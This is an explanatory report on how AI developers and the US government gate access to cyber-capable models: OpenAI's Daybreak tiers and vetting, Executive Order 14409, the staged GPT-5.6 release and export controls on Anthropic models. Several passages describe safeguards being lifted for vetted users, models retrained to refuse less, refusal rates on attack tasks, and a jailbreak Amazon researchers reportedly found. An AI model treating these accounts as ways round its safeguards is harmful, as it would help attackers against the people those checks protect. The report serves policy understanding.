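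A request to analyse a compiled program may come from a defender or an attacker. Software companies usually write programs in readable source code, translate them into machine instructions, and ship only the instructions. Working out what a program does from those instructions is called reverse engineering. A bank's analyst may do it to find out whether an e-mail attachment steals passwords, while an attacker may do it to find a flaw in a product that thousands of companies use.

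OpenAI has moved reverse engineering between tiers. In April it presented this as a new capability of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that only the highest tiers could request. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) listed it among the tasks for which ordinary approved members would meet fewer refusals. By June OpenAI listed it under authorised offensive testing, for which it recommended GPT-5.5-Cyber. The November table does not mention reverse engineering, so the tier an analyst needs depends on the purpose of the work.

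With standard access, the analyst can get help with general defensive work, but a filter may block a request to analyse how the attachment works. Daybreak Blue should allow that request, because malware analysis is one of the tier's listed uses. The analyst could also use Blue to search a compiled product for vulnerabilities, if the bank owns the product or has explicit permission to analyse it. The analyst would need Daybreak Red to turn a new flaw into a sophisticated attack that proves how much damage the flaw could do.

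In May OpenAI illustrated the difference by asking for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable test server to run it against. It still refused to try the attack on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do so.

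OpenAI uses filters outside the model to screen inputs and outputs, and training also makes the model tend to refuse certain requests. Daybreak Blue removes the filters for security work but keeps the trained refusals. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI supplies models that it has retrained to refuse less.

OpenAI built a test from advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Daybreak Blue 2.0%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue therefore gives almost no extra help with this kind of work. The test does not measure everyday defence, for which OpenAI recommends Blue.

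The specialised models are not always more skilled. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but it scored lower on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter and less detailed reports. Atom Heart Magazine reports similarly mixed results for GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 48.45% on one exploit test against Astra's 42.43%, but solved 90 of 288 challenges on another where Astra solved 96. Much of the benefit to Red members is that the model refuses less of their work.

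### How an individual qualifies

Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Daybreak Blue. A company called Persona checks each applicant's identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID, bank-style "know your customer" checks, and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI then decides whether to grant access.

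These checks make it harder to apply under a false name, but they are much weaker against a criminal group that recruits someone with genuine documents and a clean record. OpenAI would have to catch that person later through monitoring.

To protect accounts from theft, OpenAI has required individual members since 1 September to turn on Advanced Account Security and log in with a physical security key. The key stores a secret that never leaves it, so a fake login page cannot capture the secret as it could a password. Members without a key keep ChatGPT but return to standard access. The key does not help if an attacker already controls a computer on which the member has logged in, or if the member lets someone else use the account.

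Finally, Daybreak is off by default, so the member has to switch it on for each request. Since 20 November, individuals have had to sign in to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with a ChatGPT account to use it. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that their API keys still work, but security requests sent with them again trigger the usual refusals. Researchers who want to build Daybreak into their own software therefore need a business account.

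The identity check also shuts out some legitimate researchers. *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* (Alenezi) describes a certified bug bounty hunter's repeated failures with both a national ID and a passport. Another user in the same discussion had trouble on Windows and Android but succeeded at once on an Apple device. OpenAI lists common reasons for failing a separate check on organisations that use its API, including expired documents, documents not issued by a government, digital copies, and photographs that do not match a selfie. If the check for individuals works the same way, people whose only proof of identity is digital would fail it.

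A rejected applicant may have no way to contest the decision. According to a reply written on behalf of OpenAI's support staff in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the staff could neither override nor explain one applicant's result, and the verification did not support "retries or appeals". Anthropic, by contrast, lets rejected applicants reapply.

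Approved members have also lost access through OpenAI's mistake. A participant in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) was using Daybreak Blue normally until 18 August and found the account unverified or ineligible the next day. OpenAI later apologised for the error and asked affected members to apply again, but warned that it would judge them under its current requirements and might not restore their access. People post in support forums when something goes wrong, so these cases do not show how often the check fails.

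Independent researchers who pass every check still get less than companies. In August OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals, but by the end of November it accepted only organisations for Daybreak Red, with some exceptions that nobody could apply for. Atom Heart Magazine says individuals can get GPT-6 Cyber only by invitation. An independent researcher can therefore use GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard refusals, or an earlier model such as GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals.

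### How a company qualifies

A company starts by completing an intake form, in which it identifies itself, names a contact person, states its relationship to OpenAI and explains how it plans to use the programme. Any employee can begin the application, but an administrator of the company's OpenAI account has to approve and submit it.

The signer attests that the answers are accurate and complete after careful inquiry, that they have the authority and internal approvals to sign, that they will tell OpenAI in writing if any answer stops being true, and that the company accepts the contract terms. After sending the form, the signer completes a short check of their ID and basic facts about the company. OpenAI then reviews the request. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval.

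An approved company sets up access for named employees or particular software projects. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most teams to start with Blue, since Red requires separate approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, companies also need single sign-on, multi-factor authentication, managed devices and minimal permissions for each user, according to Atom Heart Magazine. API requests must come from approved IP addresses, which makes a stolen key harder to use elsewhere.

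The contract is an addendum to OpenAI's ordinary services agreement. The version OpenAI published in August 2026 allows a company to use the programme only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by its own staff. This includes security testing, vulnerability research, malware analysis, incident response and planning authorised attacks on the company's own systems. The addendum forbids unauthorised access, credential theft, the removal of data, denial-of-service attacks and helping sanctioned organisations or known malicious groups. A company may not share its approved accounts or keys, or sell the capabilities, without OpenAI's written consent. It must report suspected misuse immediately.

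The addendum lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion", including suspending or ending access without a refund, asking for more documents and adding new limits. If a company's approved accounts or keys are used in breach of the terms and a third party is harmed, the company must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and the usual limits on the company's liability do not apply. A government body is exempt from this clause if the law prevents it from agreeing to it.

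The addendum contains no right of appeal, no requirement that OpenAI give reasons for a suspension, and no clause on monitoring or data retention. OpenAI does monitor members, and its August post lists monitoring among its access controls. Approval does not include "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not store a customer's requests. In April OpenAI said it might limit permissive models where it could not see how customers used them.

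A company that accepts these terms gets a useful capability but little assurance of keeping it. If the company builds its defences around Daybreak and OpenAI suspends its access by mistake, the addendum provides no procedure for getting that access back.

Governments apply through a separate form, and those OpenAI approves for its government version are subject to extra terms. These terms prohibit offensive operations and allow use only to defend government systems or infrastructure that a government has validated. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the bodies with access to its cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

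Organisations that do not want to run such a model themselves can hire a firm that already has access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco among the company's partners. The partner uses the model and passes the results to the client, who gets no direct access. This helps organisations without specialist staff, but it also lets approved firms sell a service that their unapproved competitors cannot offer. Mboizi's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months.

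### The dispute over members' data

Security researchers put sensitive material into these models. A session may include unpatched flaws, a client's code or a method the researcher makes a living from. In late October OpenAI told members by e-mail that it would use Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts from 29 November to improve its models, including their safeguards against cyber misuse. The change would apply even to members who had turned training off.

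This reversed an earlier protection. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* that individuals have to use Advanced Account Security to get Daybreak, and that this setting automatically switches training off. Business and enterprise customers were exempt, so the risk of losing control of their data fell on the same independent researchers who could not get Daybreak Red.

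After complaints, OpenAI sent a second e-mail promising a way to opt out. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at the company, told Johnson in November that members could continue to opt out of training. He said OpenAI would use the data it collected to prevent abuse and would not train on defenders' work. This is a narrower use than the one in the first e-mail, which was to improve OpenAI's models in general. Even by Matin's account, OpenAI may still use opted-out members' sessions for safety purposes.

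OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping some records. If it removes filters for a member, it needs another way to notice misuse, and the obvious way is to monitor what the member does. Researchers have an equally practical concern, since a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it from OpenAI. Separate rules for abuse monitoring and model training would partly address this concern, but members would still have to trust OpenAI to keep the two separate.

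### Biology and medicine

Daybreak reduces refusals only for security work, and Anthropic's programme leaves the biology safeguards on, so being verified for either does not help a biologist. Both companies have separate arrangements for life scientists, whose questions can be just as ambiguous. A vaccine researcher may need to know how a virus evades the immune system, and so may someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous.

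In the 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. Approved users would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block content on making weapons. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force that year allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance. These controls could include vetting, secure access, monitoring and stored logs.

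The checks have to establish different things in cybersecurity and biology. A security tester can show written permission to test a particular system, and once the owner has patched a flaw, knowledge of it becomes much less dangerous. A virus has no owner who can give permission, and a method for making it more infectious cannot be patched. A reviewer therefore has to look at the institution behind the applicant, including its approved research, laboratories and safety procedures. This favours universities and drug companies over people working alone, even more than the security programmes do.

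Governments have long experience with this kind of accreditation. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the program jointly. Each laboratory names an official responsible for compliance, and inspectors visit the site. The FBI checks everyone who needs access against grounds for exclusion set by law, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison.

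Like OpenAI's programme for companies, the pathogen scheme approves an organisation and then controls which of its people get access. But the government publishes the grounds for refusal in law, and laboratories and individuals can appeal in writing. The scheme also controls physical material, which an unregistered laboratory cannot lawfully hold, whereas a researcher whom OpenAI turns away can still go to another developer or download an open-weight model.

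## Executive Order 14409 and the release of GPT-5.6

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement for frontier models. A developer can let the government examine a very capable model before other outsiders use it, and can then choose the next users together with officials. The United States has no law for frontier models like the one it has for dangerous pathogens. The order gave federal agencies until August to work out the details. They were still doing so in late June, when the government asked OpenAI to withhold its new model, GPT-5.6, from most of its customers.

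### What the order provides

Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the order to models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The administration had previously resisted this kind of oversight and had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office. A May draft had a longer review period than the final text. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* relayed reports that the government might ask for models 90 days before public release, which would have given the Pentagon time to examine them, secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the scheme should be delayed the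 order for weeks.

The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies its review to *covered frontier models*, which it defines by cyber capability alone, so a model dangerous only in biology would not be covered. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capability and to set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

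The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it significant that an intelligence agency leads the evaluation of commercial products. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of this part of the scheme, because the order requires the NSA to run its benchmarking whether or not they cooperate. Without a developer's help, though, the agency could not test a closed model until it went on sale.

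Tech Policy Press counts the classified benchmark among the order's accountability gaps. Officials have a security reason to keep it secret, because a detailed description could show attackers which capabilities the government fears most. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats two equally capable models alike.

Once a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners". News reports, including one by the Associated Press in June, often shortened this to 30 days before public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the Congressional Research Service, quotes the correct wording. A developer that hands over a covered model on 1 March and uses the full period would release it to trusted partners on 31 March and to the public whenever it chooses. The order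 doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before the public does. The change from 90 days in the reported draft to 30 in the final text was therefore a smaller concession than it looks, because the 90 days ran until public release, while the 30 days end when trusted partners get access.

The order also lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order gives no other criteria for choosing them, and it does not specify who decides when the government objects to a partner the developer wants, or how an organisation could ask to join.

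Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but they may still use their existing powers under other laws, which section 5 leaves intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models.

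Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A bank that officials keep off the partner list cannot sue under the order, and neither can a developer whose model they hold for longer than 30 days. Either would need to base its suit on a breach of some other law. Such clauses are standard in executive orders, but this one leaves applicants with even less protection than the written appeals available under the pathogen scheme.

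Section 2(c), by contrast, told CISA to issue directives and guidance within 30 days that would, among other things, make it easier for state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators to get cybersecurity tools. These include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The section's examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are unlikely to get an early invitation from a developer that looks for partners whose failure would affect 100 million people. The section does not promise them a model or money to pay for one. A hospital without security staff would also need somebody to check and repair any flaws the model found.

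### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the model's initial release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

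OpenAI's own results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the largest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws and used about a third as many output tokens. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself, so OpenAI rated it below "Critical". The company had spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to break the model's safeguards. It thought the model was ready for a wide launch, and Altman wrote on X that it had been planning one, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

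The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. It covered all three versions, although officials were worried about the most capable one. OpenAI described Terra, the middle version, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, and any customer could already buy GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI also reported strong improvements in cyber capability for all three versions, which gave some reason to include Terra.

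Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the 20 companies. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. In the most detailed account, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said that it shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI therefore proposed the companies, and officials could at least object to them. Neither OpenAI nor the government published the names, the grounds for an objection or the number of companies officials rejected, if any.

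TechCentral reports that Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI itself picks customers in Daybreak, so he was objecting to the government's role as much as to the selection of customers. His objection is still consistent with OpenAI's argument in April that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. In its announcement, the company said that this kind of process kept its best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and should not become the long-term default.

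The preview resembled the order's scheme but did not follow it closely, because most of the scheme did not exist yet.

| Step | Under the order | With GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | The NSA director decides, using a classified threshold | No designation announced; the threshold was not due until 1 August |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the preview, but did not say for how long |
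| Choice of partners | Developer and government together | OpenAI proposed names and officials gave feedback |
| Purpose of partners' access | Secure innovation and the security of critical infrastructure | Testing the safeguards and preparing a wider release |
| Public release | No date or limit | 13 days after the preview began |

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) adds that this followed more meetings and testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A White House official disputed the wording, saying that no such permission was "required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

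OpenAI put all three versions on general sale on 9 July. In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say what the changes were. He supported government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly.

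The process was fairly quick. Excluded customers waited 13 days and could use GPT-5.5 in the meantime, which is a minor inconvenience if the testing uncovered a serious problem. It is hard to judge whether it did while the changes remain secret. OpenAI and the government never explained how they chose which customers to include, so those left out could not tell whether the process was fair.

### Gold Eagle and the reported White House list

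In the week after GPT-5.6 went on sale, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that section 2(d) of the order had called for. It is meant to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Treasury sets it up with advice from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

If five companies scan the same open-source project with capable models, its maintainers may get five reports of one flaw and have to work out that they match. Under the order, the clearinghouse should divide up the scanning so that companies do not unknowingly search the same code, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to repair first, and help distribute the patches. Anthropic's ledger shows many duplicates and few patches, a problem that better coordination would address but finding more flaws would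 not.

CNBC reported a very different role for Gold Eagle. Its 17 July article, republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter. They said the administration was deciding which companies and entities could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Glasswing and Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites one source as saying that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies for access to new models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approval for AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

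The denial covers only the decision to release a model. A government can leave that decision to the developer and still insist on approving the early customers. This is close to what happened with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched on a date it announced itself, but it showed officials the list of users.

CNBC's claim about Gold Eagle is also hard to reconcile with the order. Section 2(d) describes a clearinghouse for handling software flaws and doesn't mention access to models. Under section 3, developers and the government choose partners jointly. Officials may have given the clearinghouse an extra task, or the source may have mixed up two parts of the order. Quartz (2026) and The Next Web repeated the claim, but they relied on CNBC and so add no further support.

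Later events support part of the report. By August, Anthropic was adding organisations to Glasswing in collaboration with the government, and since October it has reviewed every applicant for Specialized Access with officials. But the claim in its broadest form does not fit how the accredited channels work. Anthropic has described joint review only for its highest tier, and under OpenAI's published procedure for Daybreak, the company approves applicants. Thousands of people use these programmes, and the White House would need a large staff to vet each of them. The evidence suggests that the government strongly influenced who got the most capable models first, but had much less influence over who got access later.

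Little was known about the trusted partners. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America, but companies that wanted to join could not find out how partners were chosen. A company can prepare for Red Team Access by getting a security certificate, because Anthropic publishes the requirement. With no published criteria to prepare for, companies seeking trusted partner status are more likely to try their contacts in the administration or at the developer.

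### A framework the public cannot read

The order required the voluntary framework by 1 August. The White House announced two days later that it had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

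The White House then declined to publish the framework, which many observers had expected to see. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that something being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that important technology should not have "secret, voluntary rules".

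Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from anonymous Axios sources who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If that account is right, the framework's wording is looser than the order's, which depends on a measured threshold of cyber capability. The classified threshold may make the definition precise, but only for the companies that officials tell about it.

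The sources also said that during the 30 days the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and keep detailed logs of who did. These measures address developers' reasonable worry that an unreleased model could leak from a government office, which would harm its owner as much as a leak from its own servers. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. Testing a nearly finished model gives more relevant results than testing an early one, because later training and safeguards can change what a model does. But it also leaves the developer less time to fix any problems officials find before launch.

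Open models are exempt. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting an open model after its release. This is a large security gap. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so review before release would be more useful for open models than for closed ones.

Some arguments also favor the exemption. Anyone can examine an open model once it is released, and restricting it to a few trusted partners would defeat the purpose of publishing it. The framework also could not bind foreign developers. On the day CNBC published its report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. A review that slowed only American open models would give companies like Moonshot an advantage. The White House has not said publicly whether it exempted open models for any of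 these reasons.

Axios reported that companies that officials had not invited to discuss the secret framework did not know its contents, and that firms with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside it. By September, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was asking the White House to publish the framework, Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Allied governments also lacked basic information, including whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

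### Can a developer refuse?

The order does not require developers to submit models, and the framework carries no known penalty. Lawyers doubted from the start that participation would really be voluntary. Ropes & Gray warned that the review periods, the trusted-partner tier and the clearinghouse could become "de facto compliance expectations". Mondaq's article argues that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk reputational damage and closer national security scrutiny.

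OpenAI's case is the best test so far. The Center for American Progress argues that the company must have noticed how the government had treated Anthropic two weeks earlier. An order from Lutnick's department had made Anthropic lose its newest models within days of launching them, and Lutnick was now asking about GPT-5.6. OpenAI could see the risk without a threat from him.

Some evidence counts against this reading. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain why the cooperation began. It may still explain why OpenAI accepted the limit on customers, which it openly disliked. OpenAI's stated reason was that a short preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Launching immediately would have made the model broadly available sooner,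 so OpenAI evidently expected that refusing the limit would delay broad release more than accepting it.

Meta is a partial counterexample. In late June, OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their models for government review, but Meta had not signed an agreement to do so. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly called on Meta to join. A large company could therefore stay outside for a while, but officials did not treat its absence as a private business decision, and by August Meta was at the White House meeting on the framework.

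Some critics call the result a licensing system. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules. The comparison overstates the government's legal power over OpenAI, which would have broken no known law by launching on 26 June, but it describes the company's bargaining position more accurately. OpenAI had to wait as a licence applicant would, but without the protections of an ordinary licensing law, which usually sets out what applicants must show and lets them challenge a refusal.

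Participation is probably voluntary for developers of open models, which the framework reportedly excludes, and for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, which it is likely to leave out. The few companies that sell the most capable closed models can lawfully refuse, but refusing is risky. Their customers have no choice. A security firm that officials kept off the GPT-5.6 list had not agreed to the arrangement, and the order gave it no right to complain.

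### What had changed by December

The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a review published by the law firm Baker Botts at the end of October, mentions no published framework, criteria or list of partners. As of December, there is no known public list of partners.

Companies have kept showing models to the government. Google said on 21 July that it had given officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but it did not report restricting customer access as OpenAI had. The autumn launches of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2 also differed from that of GPT-5.6 because, according to public descriptions, the developers mainly chose the early users themselves. Those descriptions do not establish whether the NSA designated any of these models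 as covered, or how long officials had access before launch.

This change fits Altman's prediction that the next release would be smoother. It may also mean that the developers had learned what officials wanted and restricted their models before being asked. By autumn both companies had channels that kept the most dangerous capabilities away from unverified users, so the government had less reason to ask for a special preview.

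Meanwhile the administration began to rely more on companies' promises. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, and independent outside auditors. Baker Botts explains that it also commits them to having a board committee review the audits. The accord covers biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity. It has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

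The accord covers how companies control their models but sets no rules on who may use them, so the June scheme for choosing partners remains in place. It has also led to another kind of early access. In November OpenAI named four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and cited its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will be able to study some models before their release. OpenAI chose these organisations itself and published their names and tasks. Neither OpenAI nor the government had published such details about the first users of GPT-5.6.

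Outsiders have less official evidence about AI systems than before. By August, the Commerce Department centre that had tested GPT-5.6 had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that the public should not have to accept what AI systems produce solely on trust in institutions.

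On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It first met in late October and is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due 120 days after the announcement, in early February 2027.

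## The order cutting foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required it to get a licence before any foreign person used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models off for every customer. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

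### From launch to shutdown

The administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls before the company launched either model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials made the threat around the start of June, after learning that a foreign organisation had been using Mythos. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had ended its access without needing the threat.

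Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The Miami Herald cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) made the weaker claim that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government did not object.

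Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. Sources familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026) that he brought it up during a call with White House officials that had been scheduled about something else. Axios reported that he called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to raise his concerns. At least five other companies contacted senior officials by Friday morning.

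Accounts of that Friday differ as well. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Both models were still running when the letter arrived, so the administration had asked before it used a legal order. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for any breach. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

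| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved |
| 1 July | The general public | The approved US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

A second letter from Lutnick partly restored access on 26 June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, which has more safeguards than Mythos 5, and nobody could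 buy Fable 5 for another five days.

### How using a model can count as an export

An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

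Under these regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. A chip designer in California who shows a controlled design to a colleague from India, for example, may need a licence for India.

BIS usually makes new rules through a public comment process. Lawfare explains that BIS can avoid the delay of that process by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth because it required a licence for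 any destination and for any foreign person anywhere.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so the order mainly extended the restriction to other foreign nationals. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Commerce could argue that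 a customer in Canada, for example, might pass a model's answers to one of the military intelligence services covered by the regulation.

The larger legal question is whether a person who uses a hosted model receives any controlled technology, since the weights stay on the server. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown points out that the bill would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

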